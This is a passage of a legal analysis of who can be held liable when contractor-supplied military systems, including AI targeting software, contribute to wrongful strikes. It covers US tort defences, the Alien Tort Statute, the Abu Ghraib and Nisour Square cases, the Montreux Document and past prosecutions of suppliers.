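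The government won anyway, under the combatant-activities exception. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but excludes claims "arising out of" combatant activities in time of war. Judge Reinhardt applied the exception to undeclared wars too. He reasoned that Congress did not want troops to hesitate for fear of lawsuits, that compensating a few victims of negligence among the countless victims of war would make little sense, and that few Americans would want to punish their own forces for acts of self-preservation. He added that it makes no difference whether the target "performs the function we believe it does". On that reading, the government would be immune if it bombed a school that it had mistaken for a barracks.

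The companies did not have sovereign immunity, but the court held that the same exception displaced the claims against them. It reasoned that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom authorised military force is directed. Although Aegis may have been meant partly to protect American sailors, it was not meant to protect the people it was used to target. The court therefore never examined whether Aegis was defective. It remarked in a footnote that if the crew had known the aircraft was civilian, there would have been "no basis at all" for a negligence claim against the makers, presumably because the system would not have misled the crew.

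Soon after shooting down the plane, the United States announced that it would make *ex gratia* payments to the victims' families. Iran sued the United States in the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in 1996, and the makers of Aegis had no part in the settlement. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian dead, with $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others. The payment for a wage earner was fifty times what the US military later paid for each person killed at the hospital in Kunduz.

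### How contractors came to share the government's protection

In the United States, claims for negligence and defective products normally arise under state law. Federal law sometimes displaces, or preempts, state law, and contractors have relied on preemption in most of the cases that follow.

The oldest rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Yearsley v. Ross Const. Co.* (1940). A company building dikes in the Missouri River for the government created artificial erosion that washed away part of a neighbouring property. The court held that a contractor is not liable for carrying out work that the government validly authorised, unless the contractor exceeds its authority.

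In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026) that *Yearsley* is a defence to liability and does not make a contractor immune from suit. If a trial judge rejects the defence before trial, the contractor cannot appeal immediately and must usually wait for a final judgment, which can add to its legal costs.

The government contractor defence for product designs dates from 1988, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, died in a training crash off Virginia Beach because he could not open the escape hatch. It opened outward, as the government's contract required, and his father argued that a safe hatch would have opened inward. The manufacturer could not satisfy both the contract and that version of state law. The court held that a supplier of military equipment escapes liability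 for a design defect if three things are true:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew of and the United States did not.

The first two conditions limit the defence to designs that officials chose. Nobody may sue the government over such a choice, because the Tort Claims Act also excludes claims based on officials' use of discretion. A judgment against the manufacturer would still burden the government indirectly, through higher prices. The third condition removes the manufacturer's incentive to keep quiet about a danger it knows of.

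Critics found it odd that Justice Scalia, who usually opposed judge-made federal law, wrote the *Boyle* opinion. *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* (2025), a law review article, argues that the result follows instead from the Constitution's text and structure and from the executive's authority to buy specialised equipment.

*Boyle* did not involve combat, but the Ninth Circuit extended its reasoning to combat equipment in the Flight 655 case. In *Saleh v. Titan Corporation* (2009), the D.C. Circuit went further and extended it to services. Former detainees at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq had sued two contractors that supplied interpreters and interrogators there, alleging abuse. Judge Silberman, writing for the majority, described the policy of the exception as "the elimination of tort from the battlefield". The court held that a claim fails if the contractor was "integrated into combatant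 activities over which the military retains command authority" and the claim arises out of those activities, even if no order conflicted with state law.

The D.C. Circuit left some contractors outside its rule. State law would still apply if a contract described only the required results and let the company decide how to achieve them, because the military could not have kept command authority over the work. Many software contracts look similar to this.

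Five years later the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, adopted the same test in litigation against KBR. Soldiers and others said that smoke from the company's open waste-burning pits at bases in Iraq and Afghanistan had made them ill. By then, an integrator whose engineers worked under a US headquarters could reasonably have expected to defeat almost any claim over a strike without a trial.

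### The bombing at Bagram

In 2016, Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, confronted Ahmad Nayeb, who was walking towards a Veterans Day race. Nayeb detonated a suicide vest, killing five people, wounding seventeen and leaving Hencely with a fractured skull and brain injuries.

Nayeb was a Taliban operative who worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, which provided logistics there under a contract with the Army. The military's Afghan First programme required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible. The military had interviewed Nayeb, learned of his past involvement with the Taliban and approved him. Fluor then had to supervise him and escort him when he was away from his work site. According to the Army's investigation, the company let him borrow tools he did not need for his job, and he used them to build the bomb. It also relied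 on a sign-out sheet instead of escorting him off the base. On the day of the attack he was out of sight for nearly an hour. The Army named Fluor's complacency and lack of reasonable supervision as the primary contributing factor.

Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts dismissed the case under the KBR test, even though they assumed that Fluor had disobeyed the military. On 22 April 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court reversed those rulings in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*.

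Justice Thomas began by noting that no provision of the Constitution or federal statute expressly bars such a suit, and that the combatant-activities exception does not itself apply to contractors. The remaining possible bar was *Boyle*, which he read as protecting a contractor only when the government directed it to do the very thing at issue in the lawsuit. Fluor's contract required it to hire Afghans, but did not require it to leave Nayeb unsupervised or lend him tools.

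The majority then rejected what the Fourth Circuit had called "battlefield preemption". Even if the federal interest in combat can displace state law, it does so only when the challenged action "can reasonably be considered the military's own conduct or decision" and state law would conflict with that decision. War powers do not by themselves bar lawsuits. In 1804 the court had held a Navy captain liable for seizing a Danish ship on orders that exceeded the president's authority, and in 1852 it upheld a judgment against a colonel who had taken a merchant's goods during the Mexican-American War. Thomas noted that the Pentagon had told contractors in 2008 not to expect to avoid accountability for their own actions by invoking the government's sovereignty.

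The majority also rejected the government's intermediate rule, which would have preempted any claim arising from both combatant activities and a contractor's actions within the scope of its contract. That rule would have protected a company like Palantir nearly as well as the old test, since its contract covers building and running a targeting system.

Two remarks in the opinion are directly relevant to software. Restating *Boyle*, Thomas wrote that state law would generally not be preempted if the government bought a stock model, or if its specifications did not address the alleged defect. He repeated *Boyle*'s example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling capacity. The manufacturer can meet that specification and still include a safety feature that state law requires. These remarks were not strictly necessary to the decision, because Fluor had allegedly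 violated its instructions rather than filled a gap in them. But lower courts will find them hard to ignore, because the majority compared Fluor's contract to the air conditioner example.

### The dissent and the contractors' reaction

Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh, would have dismissed the suit because the Constitution gives war powers to the federal government alone. (Kavanaugh had been in the majority in the Abu Ghraib case as an appeals judge.) Alito objected that this suit would put military policy on trial, but he did not defend the Fourth Circuit's test. Fluor had said it would blame the Army for letting Nayeb onto the base, so jurors might have to decide whether officers had accepted too much risk to win Afghan support. Lawyers could demand security documents and cross-examine commanders.

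He also thought it unfair that, because the Army is immune, South Carolina law could make Fluor pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the Army had been negligent too. He added that since the injury happened in Afghanistan, a court might have to apply Afghan law as it stood in 2016, and that the Afghan civil code covered most of this area of law in a few sentences. The majority replied that American courts have long applied foreign law, and that both sides had relied on South Carolina law anyway.

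Alito's worry that such lawsuits would try the military by proxy seems overstated when the claim is about a missing escort. It has more force for targeting software, because an officer's decision comes between the software's recommendation and every death.

Contractors' lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed. In Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026), Robert Wagman of Bracewell said that the decision "does not change anything" and that contractors can still invoke immunity in certain cases. Alex Sarria of Miller & Chevalier called the new standard "unworkable" because the government asks contractors to support nearly every part of a mission without always telling them how. His firm has also argued that the court gave too little weight to the military's approval of Nayeb and to the likelihood that the military knew how Fluor was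 running its tool and sign-out procedures.

Sarria describes the problem accurately, but that description is also a fair reason for the rule. If the military did not say how to do something, the contractor chose, so a court has no military decision to protect. Congress could restore the wider protection by statute, as it has done for contractors in atomic weapons testing.

### What remains of the Flight 655 and Abu Ghraib rulings

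The test in *Saleh* no longer applies. In its August 2026 analysis of *Hencely*, the Congressional Research Service lists the D.C. and Third Circuits among the courts whose interpretations no longer stand. A contractor can still defeat a claim over something the military told it to do, but it must now identify the instruction, not just show that it worked within the chain of command.

The status of the Flight 655 ruling is less clear, because *Hencely* does not mention it. Part of the ruling's reasoning has clearly weakened. The Ninth Circuit treated the combatant-activities exception as a reason to exclude tort law from military engagements altogether, which is close to the blanket approach that the Supreme Court rejected in *Hencely*. If the Navy never specified the feature of Aegis that misled the crew, the companies chose that design themselves, and *Hencely* would seem to allow state-law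 claims over it.

The other part, that nobody owes a duty of care to the targets of authorised force, could survive. Hencely was an American soldier whom a contractor had failed to protect, while the passengers died because the Navy fired at them. A company could argue that any claim by the victim of a strike challenges the decision to fire, which is purely military. Relatives would answer that they accept the officer's authority to fire and object only to the information on the screen.

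The relatives have the better reading of *Hencely*, which focuses on the conduct that the plaintiff challenges. Of the Ninth Circuit's three reasons, only the one about singling out a few of war's many victims applies as well to a software designer as to a sailor. Fear of liability might make a sailor hesitate when there are only seconds to decide, but a designer working in an office a year earlier has time to be careful, and nobody's life depends on the designer being bold. Still, trial judges in the western states must follow *Koohi* unless they find it clearly irreconcilable with the Supreme Court's decision, and many would probably hesitate to do so.

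### A family sues over a school

Suppose a system resembling Maven ranks a primary school fourteenth on a day's target list, based on a ten-year-old entry in a government database. The integrator's screen shows a priority score and a short summary by a general AI model from a second company, the model provider, but not the entry's date. An officer approves the strike within a minute, and a missile kills a girl at the school. Her parents sue both companies in a US federal court for negligence and defective design. At Minab, by contrast, no public account shows that software recommended the school.

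The companies would first deny that they owed the girl any duty. In the Ninth Circuit they would probably win on this point, which would end the case. The parents could try to distinguish her school from the Airbus, which had left a partly military airport, was flying near a battle and had not told the ship that it was civilian. They could also quote the integrator's advertising, because a company that sells its product as a way to protect civilians, as Palantir does, can't easily claim that it never had to consider them. Outside the Ninth Circuit, no precedent requires a judge to follow *Koohi*, and the parents would have a reasonable chance. Much would also depend on whose law applied, since the court might choose that of the country where the girl died.

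If the case continued, the parents would have a strong argument that the integrator's system was defective. They would need to show that a safer design was feasible, and the integrator could have printed the date beside the score, or moved old entries down the list until someone had checked them, at little cost. Courts disagree about whether software is a "product" for strict liability, particularly if a company writes it for one customer. The parents could avoid that dispute by suing for negligence, which does not require a product, but they would have to prove that the integrator was careless. The integrator would argue that the Army, as an expert user, knew its own database was old. That argument might persuade a jury, but it would not usually get the claim dismissed before trial.

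The model provider would probably win here. In many states, a company that supplies a sound component is not liable for the design of the finished product unless it took a substantial part in integrating the component. If the integrator never gave the model the date, the model could hardly have reported it. The provider's position would be much worse if the date was in the record and the model left it out of the summary, or if the provider's own staff had tuned the model to rank targets.

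The officer's approval does not automatically break the chain of causation. Courts generally ask whether the later human act was foreseeable. The integrator built the screen for officers to rely on, so an officer who relied on it did what the integrator expected. A company that promotes its software on speed would also struggle to argue that a hurried approval was unforeseeable.

The parents must also prove that the date would have made a difference. If the officer testifies that a ten-year-old entry would have prompted a request for new images, their case should reach a jury. They would probably lose if commanders had already seen warnings about old data and gone ahead, as CNN's sources say happened before Minab, or if the school had been on a strike plan for years before anyone used the software. In either case, the result would have been the same whatever the screen showed. The footnote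 about the crew of the Vincennes is most useful to a supplier here, because software cannot have misled someone who already knew of the problem.

### Whose decision was the missing date?

The integrator's defense would then depend on *Boyle* and *Hencely*. Before April 2026, it could have argued that the system was part of a combat operation under military command, and that would have been enough in several circuits. Now the court must determine who decided to leave the date off the screen.

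| How the date came to be missing | Probable result for the integrator |
|---|---|
| The Army specified a screen without dates, and the integrator warned it of the risk | Protected |
| An authorised officer told a field engineer to remove the date | Protected, if records prove the order |
| The Army tested and approved the screen, but nobody discussed dates | Disputed |
| The contract required a ranked list and was silent about dates | Not protected |
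| The integrator sold the Army the same screen that it sells to commercial customers | Not protected |
| The contract required dates, and the integrator left them out | Not protected |

The third situation is probably the most common. Companies revise targeting software continually, often with military users beside them, and nobody writes a specification for every column on a screen. Wagman advised Fluor to show that the government had approved its performance "either expressly or tacitly", and an integrator would search its emails and test reports for the same kind of evidence. A record of officers comparing two versions of the screen and choosing the simpler one would help the integrator a great deal, and much more than a signature accepting the finished system, which does not show that anyone considered the date.

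Even with the Army's detailed approval of the design, the defence would fail under *Boyle*'s third condition if the integrator knew that users were mistaking old entries for current ones and did not tell the Army. It may well have known, because its engineers sit with those users. In an ordinary case where the contract does not specify the design feature at issue, the parents would probably defeat this defence, but only after a long examination of the documents.

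The model provider, by contrast, could rarely claim that the government had designed its product, because it sold a general model, which looks like a stock product. It would depend on having already won on the question of defect. A provider that trained a special military version to detailed government requirements would have a stronger contractor defence, but the parents could fault it for being more involved.

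### Secrets and political questions

The parents now need evidence, and most of it belongs to the Pentagon. Under *United States v. Reynolds*, a 1953 Supreme Court decision, the government can withhold military secrets even if a plaintiff cannot prove the case without them. Only the government can claim this privilege, and the head of the department concerned must do so formally after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether the claim is justified, without forcing the government to disclose the secret.

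The government would very probably claim the state secrets privilege over the system's logs, the target list and the approving officer's screen. The parents could still prove much about the design from sales demonstrations, manuals and former employees. It would be harder for them to prove what this officer saw, and what the officer would have done if shown a date. A court may also dismiss a case if the secret evidence would have given the defendant a valid defence.

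After an Iraqi missile hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf in 1987, the estate of a dead sailor sued the makers of the ship's defensive weapons in *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics*. Federal courts dismissed the suit in 1990 and 1991 because nobody could try it without secret information about how the weapons worked and when the crew was allowed to use them. In the girl's case, the integrator would most likely win at this stage, even if it had lost at every earlier one.

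The privilege does not end every case, though. CACI, one of the Abu Ghraib contractors, argued to the Fourth Circuit that secrecy had forced it to defend itself "with both hands tied behind its back", but Bloomberg Law reports that the argument failed. The government also hesitates to use the privilege, which the Supreme Court has called an option of last resort. If a future administration had already published its inquiry into a strike, it would have less information to keep secret.

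The political question doctrine is less predictable. The companies would cite the dismissal of the Flight 655 families' claims in *Nejad* and the burn-pit litigation, which the Fourth Circuit dismissed in 2018 because the military had controlled the decision to use the pits. The parents would reply that the Ninth Circuit heard the Flight 655 claims despite this objection, and could find no decision by the Supreme Court or an appeals court dismissing a suit against a private party on this ground. No such decision existed in 1992, but the burn-pit dismissal is now one. In 2024, however, the Fourth Circuit rejected Fluor's political question argument because it did not yet appear that the case would require judging whether military decisions were reasonable.

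A defendant can later change the answer by its choice of defence. The parents' case is about a column on a screen, which a court can assess with the help of software experts. But if the integrator argues that the commander was to blame for approving fourteen targets in fifteen minutes, the jury has to judge the commander. The parents would therefore probably win this point early, when the judge has only their complaint to consider, but be at greater risk of losing it later. The company's chance of having the whole case dismissed rises with the military's share of the fault.

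Few integrators would want to rely on that in front of a jury. David Panzer, who represents government contractors, told Bloomberg Law that contractors may ask the government to indemnify them or charge more to cover the new risk. If the Pentagon agreed to indemnify an integrator, the girl's parents would receive public money, although they could never have sued the government.

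## Contractors in Iraq: Abu Ghraib, Nisour Square and claims under international law

The parents in the last example sued under state law. From 1980, foreigners harmed abroad could also try to sue in US courts for violations of international law, under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789. Three Iraqis won $42 million from a military contractor this way in 2024. They lost the award in August 2026 because of a Supreme Court ruling about surveillance software.

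### The interrogators at Abu Ghraib

After invading Iraq in 2003, the US military held thousands of people at Abu Ghraib prison and did not have enough interrogators. The government hired some from CACI Premier Technology, a Virginia company, through a contracting officer at the Department of the Interior. *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026), a decision by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, describes what followed. CACI worried that many of the people it sent were not qualified. The interrogators formally reported to military officers, but the military barely supervised them. They also told military police how to treat detainees. Reports of abuse reached CACI's headquarters in October 2003, but the company did nothing to stop it.

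The three plaintiffs were Suhail Al Shimari (a school principal), Asa'ad Zuba'e (a fruit vendor) and Salah Al-Ejaili (a journalist). Military police subjected them to sexual assault, forced nudity, attacks by dogs and threats against their families. The plaintiffs alleged that CACI interrogators had conspired with the military police to "soften up" detainees for questioning, but not that any interrogator had physically abused them. CACI's liability therefore depended on what its staff told others to do, which makes the case relevant to a company that recommends targets.

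They sued in 2008, bringing twenty claims under the Alien Tort Statute and state law, and later dropped the state claims. The first jury deadlocked in April 2024. At the second trial that November, the jury considered only two claims, conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. It awarded each man $3 million in compensatory damages and $11 million in punitive damages.

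On 12 March 2026 the Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict by two votes to one. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026) reports that the court held CACI could not share the government's immunity, because the company never argued that the government had authorised the specific acts. The court also held that the rule from *Saleh v. Titan*, which had defeated other Abu Ghraib detainees' claims, displaced only state law. State secrets did not bar the case, since the parties had already tried it without revealing any.

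CACI also argued that the case required judges to second-guess the military. The court replied that judges can decide whether military conduct was lawful, even if they may be unable to decide whether it was reasonable. Torture is never lawful, so the judges did not have to assess military judgement. The distinction would help a software supplier, because a mistaken strike usually raises the question of whether the officers took reasonable care.

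### Cisco and the Golden Shield

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the technology company Cisco faced claims about people whom software had allegedly helped to identify. The plaintiffs practised Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese Communist Party banned in 1999. Justice Sotomayor summarised their allegations in her dissent, but no court has tested them at trial.

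The Chinese Communist Party wanted a national system to track Falun Gong members online, but Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it. Cisco allegedly promised in its Chinese marketing to tailor its product to the campaign against the movement, and won contracts for the system, called the Golden Shield. Its engineers in San Jose, California, designed software that analysed patterns of internet activity to identify individual members. The company later added video surveillance with face recognition. The authorities used the system to find and arrest people, then used its data on their families to force them to renounce their beliefs.

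Software that recommends human targets works in much the same way. According to intelligence officers, Israel's Lavender turned patterns in people's communications into a list of names for officials to act on.

Maven, however, has a different purpose from the Golden Shield. If the allegations are true, the Golden Shield aided persecution whenever it worked as designed, so its victims did not need to prove a defect. A correct recommendation from Maven normally leads to an attack that the law permits. A family suing over a wrong strike must therefore show that the product was defective or that the supplier knew its customer was attacking civilians. Lavender falls between these cases, because commanders reportedly kept using it after a check suggested that about one name in ten was wrong.

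### Why the Supreme Court ended these claims

The Alien Tort Statute gives federal courts jurisdiction over a foreigner's claim for a tort, or civil wrong, "committed in violation of the law of nations", but does not define who may sue for what. Litigants rarely used it until 1980, when an appeals court allowed a Paraguayan family to sue over torture. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges could recognise a few modern claims if the international rule was clear and widely accepted and if allowing the claim was prudent. The court used three old offences as models: violations of safe conduct, attacks on the rights of ambassadors, and piracy.

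On 23 June 2026, six justices ended that practice. Justice Barrett wrote for the majority that courts "may not create new causes of action for violations of international norms". Her main reasons were that such cases almost always affect foreign policy, which belongs to the president and Congress, and that only Congress should decide who can sue for what. The court left in place its assumption that the three old offences remain actionable. Since there could be no claim for torture or persecution under the statute, nobody could be liable under it for aiding them.

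One plaintiff, a US citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. In that act, Congress did create a right to sue anyone who "subjects" a person to torture under a foreign state's authority. Barrett read "subjects" as requiring a causal connection between the defendant and the victim. She considered helping a torturer a looser connection, and noted that Congress had not mentioned aiding and abetting. She accepted that a person who orders torture can be liable under the act without carrying it out.

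Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson on the Alien Tort Statute, accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. She asked why judges may allow claims for piracy, which the statute's text does not mention, but not for genocide. She thought courts could weigh foreign policy case by case, and noted that the US government had itself condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong and that China had not objected to the suit. She also thought judges had kept use of the statute under control, citing a study that found only 300 suits by 2022, of which 52 succeeded.

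Only one justice thought that the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 covers aiding and abetting. One of her examples was an informant who passes on sensitive information so that someone else can tailor the torture to the victim's weaknesses. A company whose software supplies that information would do much the same thing. Her reading makes moral sense, but the other eight justices rejected it, and the Act's word "subjects" is an awkward fit for a supplier who never meets the victim.

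The majority's foreign-policy argument is stronger for Cisco than for CACI. A verdict against Cisco would have required finding that Chinese officials had tortured people, while the torturers at Abu Ghraib were American soldiers. Barrett also treated the 1991 law as an alternative Congress had already provided, but it covers only torture under a foreign state's authority, so the three Iraqis could not sue under it. Her argument about the powers of Congress does not depend on either point and was enough to decide the Iraqis' case.

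### The reversal of 28 August 2026

CACI had already asked the Fourth Circuit to reconsider. The Iraqis now argued that their claims corresponded to piracy, one of the three surviving offences. They said CACI had acted cruelly, for profit, without a sovereign's permission and outside any foreign government's control. The court had called the company a modern-day pirate in March.

CACI Premier Technology (2026) replied that torture is not piracy, even if the two are alike, because piracy happens at sea. It added that if torture counted as the modern equivalent of piracy, the Falun Gong plaintiffs would have won too. This second argument is very hard to answer. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed the judgment in a few paragraphs and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case, without finding that the jury had been wrong about the facts.

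The men asked the Supreme Court on 30 November to restore the verdict, according to *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026) by the Center for Constitutional Rights, whose lawyers represent them. They would succeed only if the court read its June opinion generously.

In April 2026, *Hencely* removed much of contractors' protection against state-law claims, but these plaintiffs had already dropped theirs. Although the August dismissal does not formally prevent them from suing again, time limits probably would, because the abuse took place more than twenty years ago.

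### Claims that survive

Lawyers at Freshfields, a firm that defends companies, warn that the risk of litigation "migrates rather than disappears" (Livshiz, Harkness and George (2026), in *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*). Arnold & Porter's *The End of the ATS Road* (2026) names several laws that plaintiffs may try instead, but few of them suit a family whose child died in a strike that an AI system wrongly recommended.

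| Legal basis | What a plaintiff can still claim | Main difficulty after a wrong strike |
|---|---|---|
| Alien Tort Statute | Piracy, violations of safe conduct, attacks on ambassadors' rights | Bombing a school is none of these |
| Torture Victim Protection Act | Torture or extrajudicial killing under a foreign state's authority | Does not cover US operations, companies or aiding and abetting |
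| Trafficking Victims Protection Reauthorization Act | Trafficking and forced labour, including some help with them | Concerns a different kind of harm |
| Anti-Terrorism Act | Injuries to Americans from international terrorism | Excludes acts of war |
| State tort law | Negligence, assault, wrongful death | Contractor defences, duty of care and secrecy |
| Foreign law, applied by a US court | Whatever the foreign law treats as a civil wrong | The same defences, and a judge must agree that the foreign law applies |

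State law is the most promising of these, and the Cisco case may show how far it reaches. The Falun Gong plaintiffs also alleged assault, battery and false imprisonment. They now argue that the Alien Tort Statute still lets a federal court hear those claims, because the statute covers any tort against a foreigner that violates international law, regardless of which law creates the right to sue. Both sides filed briefs on 2 September.

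Cisco says the plaintiffs raised this argument too late and that the Constitution does not allow federal courts to hear state-law claims on this basis. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026), whose author joined a brief for the plaintiffs, argues that the Constitution lets federal courts hear disputes between foreigners and Americans, which would cover most of the claims against Cisco. The plaintiffs have the stronger argument on the statute's wording. If they lose, they could still sue in state court. A family living abroad needs the argument less, because another statute already lets federal courts hear large state-law claims by foreigners against American companies.

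California may be the best place to sue. Victims of abuses abroad can use section 354.8 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure, which gives them ten years to bring certain claims arising from torture, war crimes and similar acts (Saldivar 2020). Google and Anthropic both have their headquarters in the state. But the longer limit helps only if the killing was a war crime or something comparable, so the family of someone killed by an honest mistake would have the ordinary, much shorter limit.

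Claims under foreign law have also succeeded. *EarthRights Statement on the Supreme Court's Decision in Cisco Systems* cites recent verdicts against the banana company Chiquita and the bank BNP Paribas. In 2024 a Florida jury found Chiquita liable under Colombian law for killings by a paramilitary group it had paid. In 2025 a New York jury applied Swiss law and found that BNP Paribas's banking services had helped Sudan's government commit atrocities. Neither company had staff at the killings. But each had helped a group or government notorious for attacking civilians, and a supplier to the US military would dispute that comparison.

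*Cisco* also affects claims that are settled or threatened but never decided by a court. A few companies paid millions of dollars to settle claims under the Alien Tort Statute, and such settlements may shrink, according to White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026). The notices to Microsoft and Google over Gaza are also now a weaker threat of litigation in the United States. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA* describes the ruling as removing a potential deterrent to human rights abuses.

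### Nisour Square and the criminal courts

Courts-martial convicted eleven soldiers over Abu Ghraib, but nobody from CACI faced criminal charges. The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000 lets federal courts try people for serious crimes they commit abroad while working for or accompanying the US armed forces. At first it covered only Defense Department contractors, and CACI's contract came from the Interior Department. In October 2004, Congress extended the Act to contractors of other agencies whose work supports the Defense Department's mission overseas.

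That wording mattered three years later. On 16 September 2007, guards from Blackwater, a company that protected American diplomats for the State Department, fired machine guns and grenade launchers into traffic at Nisour Square, a busy roundabout in Baghdad. Iraq's government counted 17 dead, and American prosecutors brought charges over 14 of the deaths. The guards said they had been under attack. An order from the former occupation authority shielded contractors from Iraqi courts, so only an American court could realistically try them.

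A judge dismissed the Nisour Square charges in 2009 because prosecutors had used statements that the State Department had required the guards to make, but an appeals court revived the case. Iraqi witnesses travelled to Washington, and one guard pleaded guilty and testified against the others. In 2014 a jury convicted Nicholas Slatten of murder and Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard of manslaughter and other crimes.

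On appeal, the guards argued that they had worked for diplomats, not the military. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in 2017 because their work had freed soldiers from escort duty. It also ordered a new trial for Slatten and new sentences for the other three, because it considered their 30-year terms excessive. Another jury convicted Slatten of murder in 2018, and he received a life sentence. The others received between about 12 and 15 years.

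President Trump pardoned all four on 22 December 2020. UN experts on mercenaries called the pardons an affront to justice and said they violated US obligations under international law. A pardon does not cancel civil liability, but Blackwater and its successor had already settled lawsuits by victims and their families on confidential terms.

The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000 covers crimes committed outside the United States, so it could apply to a field engineer who changed a filter in targeting software at a base in the Gulf, but not to a colleague who made the same change from Denver. Military courts have had a similar power since 2006 over contractors who accompany the forces in the field, though they have rarely used it. The War Crimes Act applies to Americans wherever they are, but a prosecutor must prove a war crime.

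In a prosecution over an AI targeting system, fault would probably be harder to prove than jurisdiction. The Nisour Square jury had to decide whether Blackwater guards had reason to fire at the people in front of them. Even involuntary manslaughter requires something close to reckless disregard for life, and a badly designed filter would seldom be evidence of that.

### The Montreux Document

Governments began discussing private military companies before Nisour Square and finished the Montreux Document a year and a day afterwards. Switzerland and the ICRC led the work, and 17 states initially endorsed the text, including the United States, Iraq and China. The document restates existing law in one part and lists more than 70 good practices in the other, without creating new obligations.

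The part on existing law distinguishes between the state that hires a company, the state where it works and the state where it is based. The hiring state keeps its own duties under IHL. It may not give a contractor work that IHL expressly assigns to a state official, such as command of a prisoner-of-war camp. A contract alone does not make everything the company does attributable to the state. The usual criminal rules, including command responsibility, apply to company staff and their managers.

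Parts of the document clearly apply to targeting companies. It defines private military and security companies by the services they provide, whatever they call themselves, and its examples include operating and maintaining weapons systems. Palantir's field engineers plausibly fall within that definition when they keep Maven running for a headquarters at war. A cloud supplier that rents out general computing power probably does not. The document also advises governments to consider, before outsourcing a service, whether it could draw the company's staff into direct participation in hostilities. The Pentagon could usefully consider this for each task Palantir's engineers perform.

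The practical advice mostly concerns armed guards. It recommends checking the company's past conduct, training staff in the rules on the use of force, and making personnel and vehicles identifiable. These recommendations do not cover how often a supplier should test its model, who must keep the logs, or what happens when an update changes the rankings during a campaign.

### When the contribution is software

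The people who planned the abuse at Abu Ghraib and those who fired at Nisour Square were at the scene. Witnesses could describe them, and lawyers could connect particular acts to particular victims. CACI's interrogators knew which prisoners they wanted the military police to "soften up". By contrast, an engineer who writes a rule for ranking targets may never learn the name of anyone it affects, and the rule's output may pass through several companies' products before an officer sees it.

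A conspiracy claim would rarely succeed against a software supplier, because conspiracy requires an agreement to do something unlawful, and a contract to help an army find military objectives is lawful. Plaintiffs would need specific evidence of an unlawful agreement, such as messages in which a company agreed to remove a check so that its customer could strike people without verifying who they were.

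Control over staff also matters less when a claim concerns a product's design. CACI argued that the military had in effect borrowed its interrogators and should be held responsible for them, but the court found enough evidence that the company could still control its employees. Palantir could make the same argument about a field engineer who takes orders from a colonel. The argument would not work for a design choice the company made at its own offices before the military received the product.

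A company's distance from the battlefield can help a plaintiff. CACI argued for years that the relevant conduct had happened in Iraq, beyond the reach of American law, and Judge Quattlebaum accepted that argument when he agreed to the reversal in August. Cisco's engineers, by contrast, allegedly worked in San Jose. A company that designs targeting software in California will find it harder to argue that the state's negligence law does not apply to it.

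## Criminal complicity: what past prosecutions of suppliers require

The *Cisco* ruling closed off most US civil claims for helping foreign abusers, but it does not bind prosecutors or foreign courts. Criminal courts in Europe have convicted suppliers who were not present at the killings, beginning with a British military court in Hamburg in 1946. No prosecutor appears to have charged a supplier of targeting software with complicity in a war crime, so the best guide to such a trial is earlier cases involving gas, chemicals, money and oil.

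### Four prosecutions

| Accused | Contribution | Charge | Latest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno Tesch | Zyklon B gas for Nazi concentration camps | Supplying gas in the knowledge that it would kill Allied nationals | Convicted and hanged in 1946 |
| Frans van Anraat | An ingredient of mustard gas, for Iraq | Complicity in genocide and war crimes | Acquitted of genocide; 16½ years in prison for war crimes |
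| Lafarge and former executives | Nearly €5.6 million for three armed groups in Syria | Financing terrorism and breaching sanctions | Convicted in April 2026; the company and eight others appealed |
| Ian Lundin and Alexandre Schneiter | Allegedly, demands that Sudan's army secure an oil area | Complicity in grave war crimes | Judgment due on 17 February 2027 |

Bruno Tesch owned a Hamburg firm that distributed Zyklon B, a pesticide. Nazi concentration camps used it to kill lice in clothing and barracks as well as people in gas chambers, so the sales alone did not prove a crime. The court's legal adviser told its members that the prosecution had to prove that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew it would be used to kill people. A former bookkeeper testified to having read a travel report in which Tesch recorded advising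 the German army to kill Jews with gas. Tesch denied it.

The court also convicted Tesch's deputy, Karl Weinbacher, who ran the firm while Tesch travelled. It had no direct evidence of what Weinbacher knew and had to infer it from his position and the firm's business. It acquitted a technician, Joachim Drosihn. The court's legal adviser had explained that even if Drosihn knew about the killing, he was not guilty unless he could influence or prevent the supply of gas.

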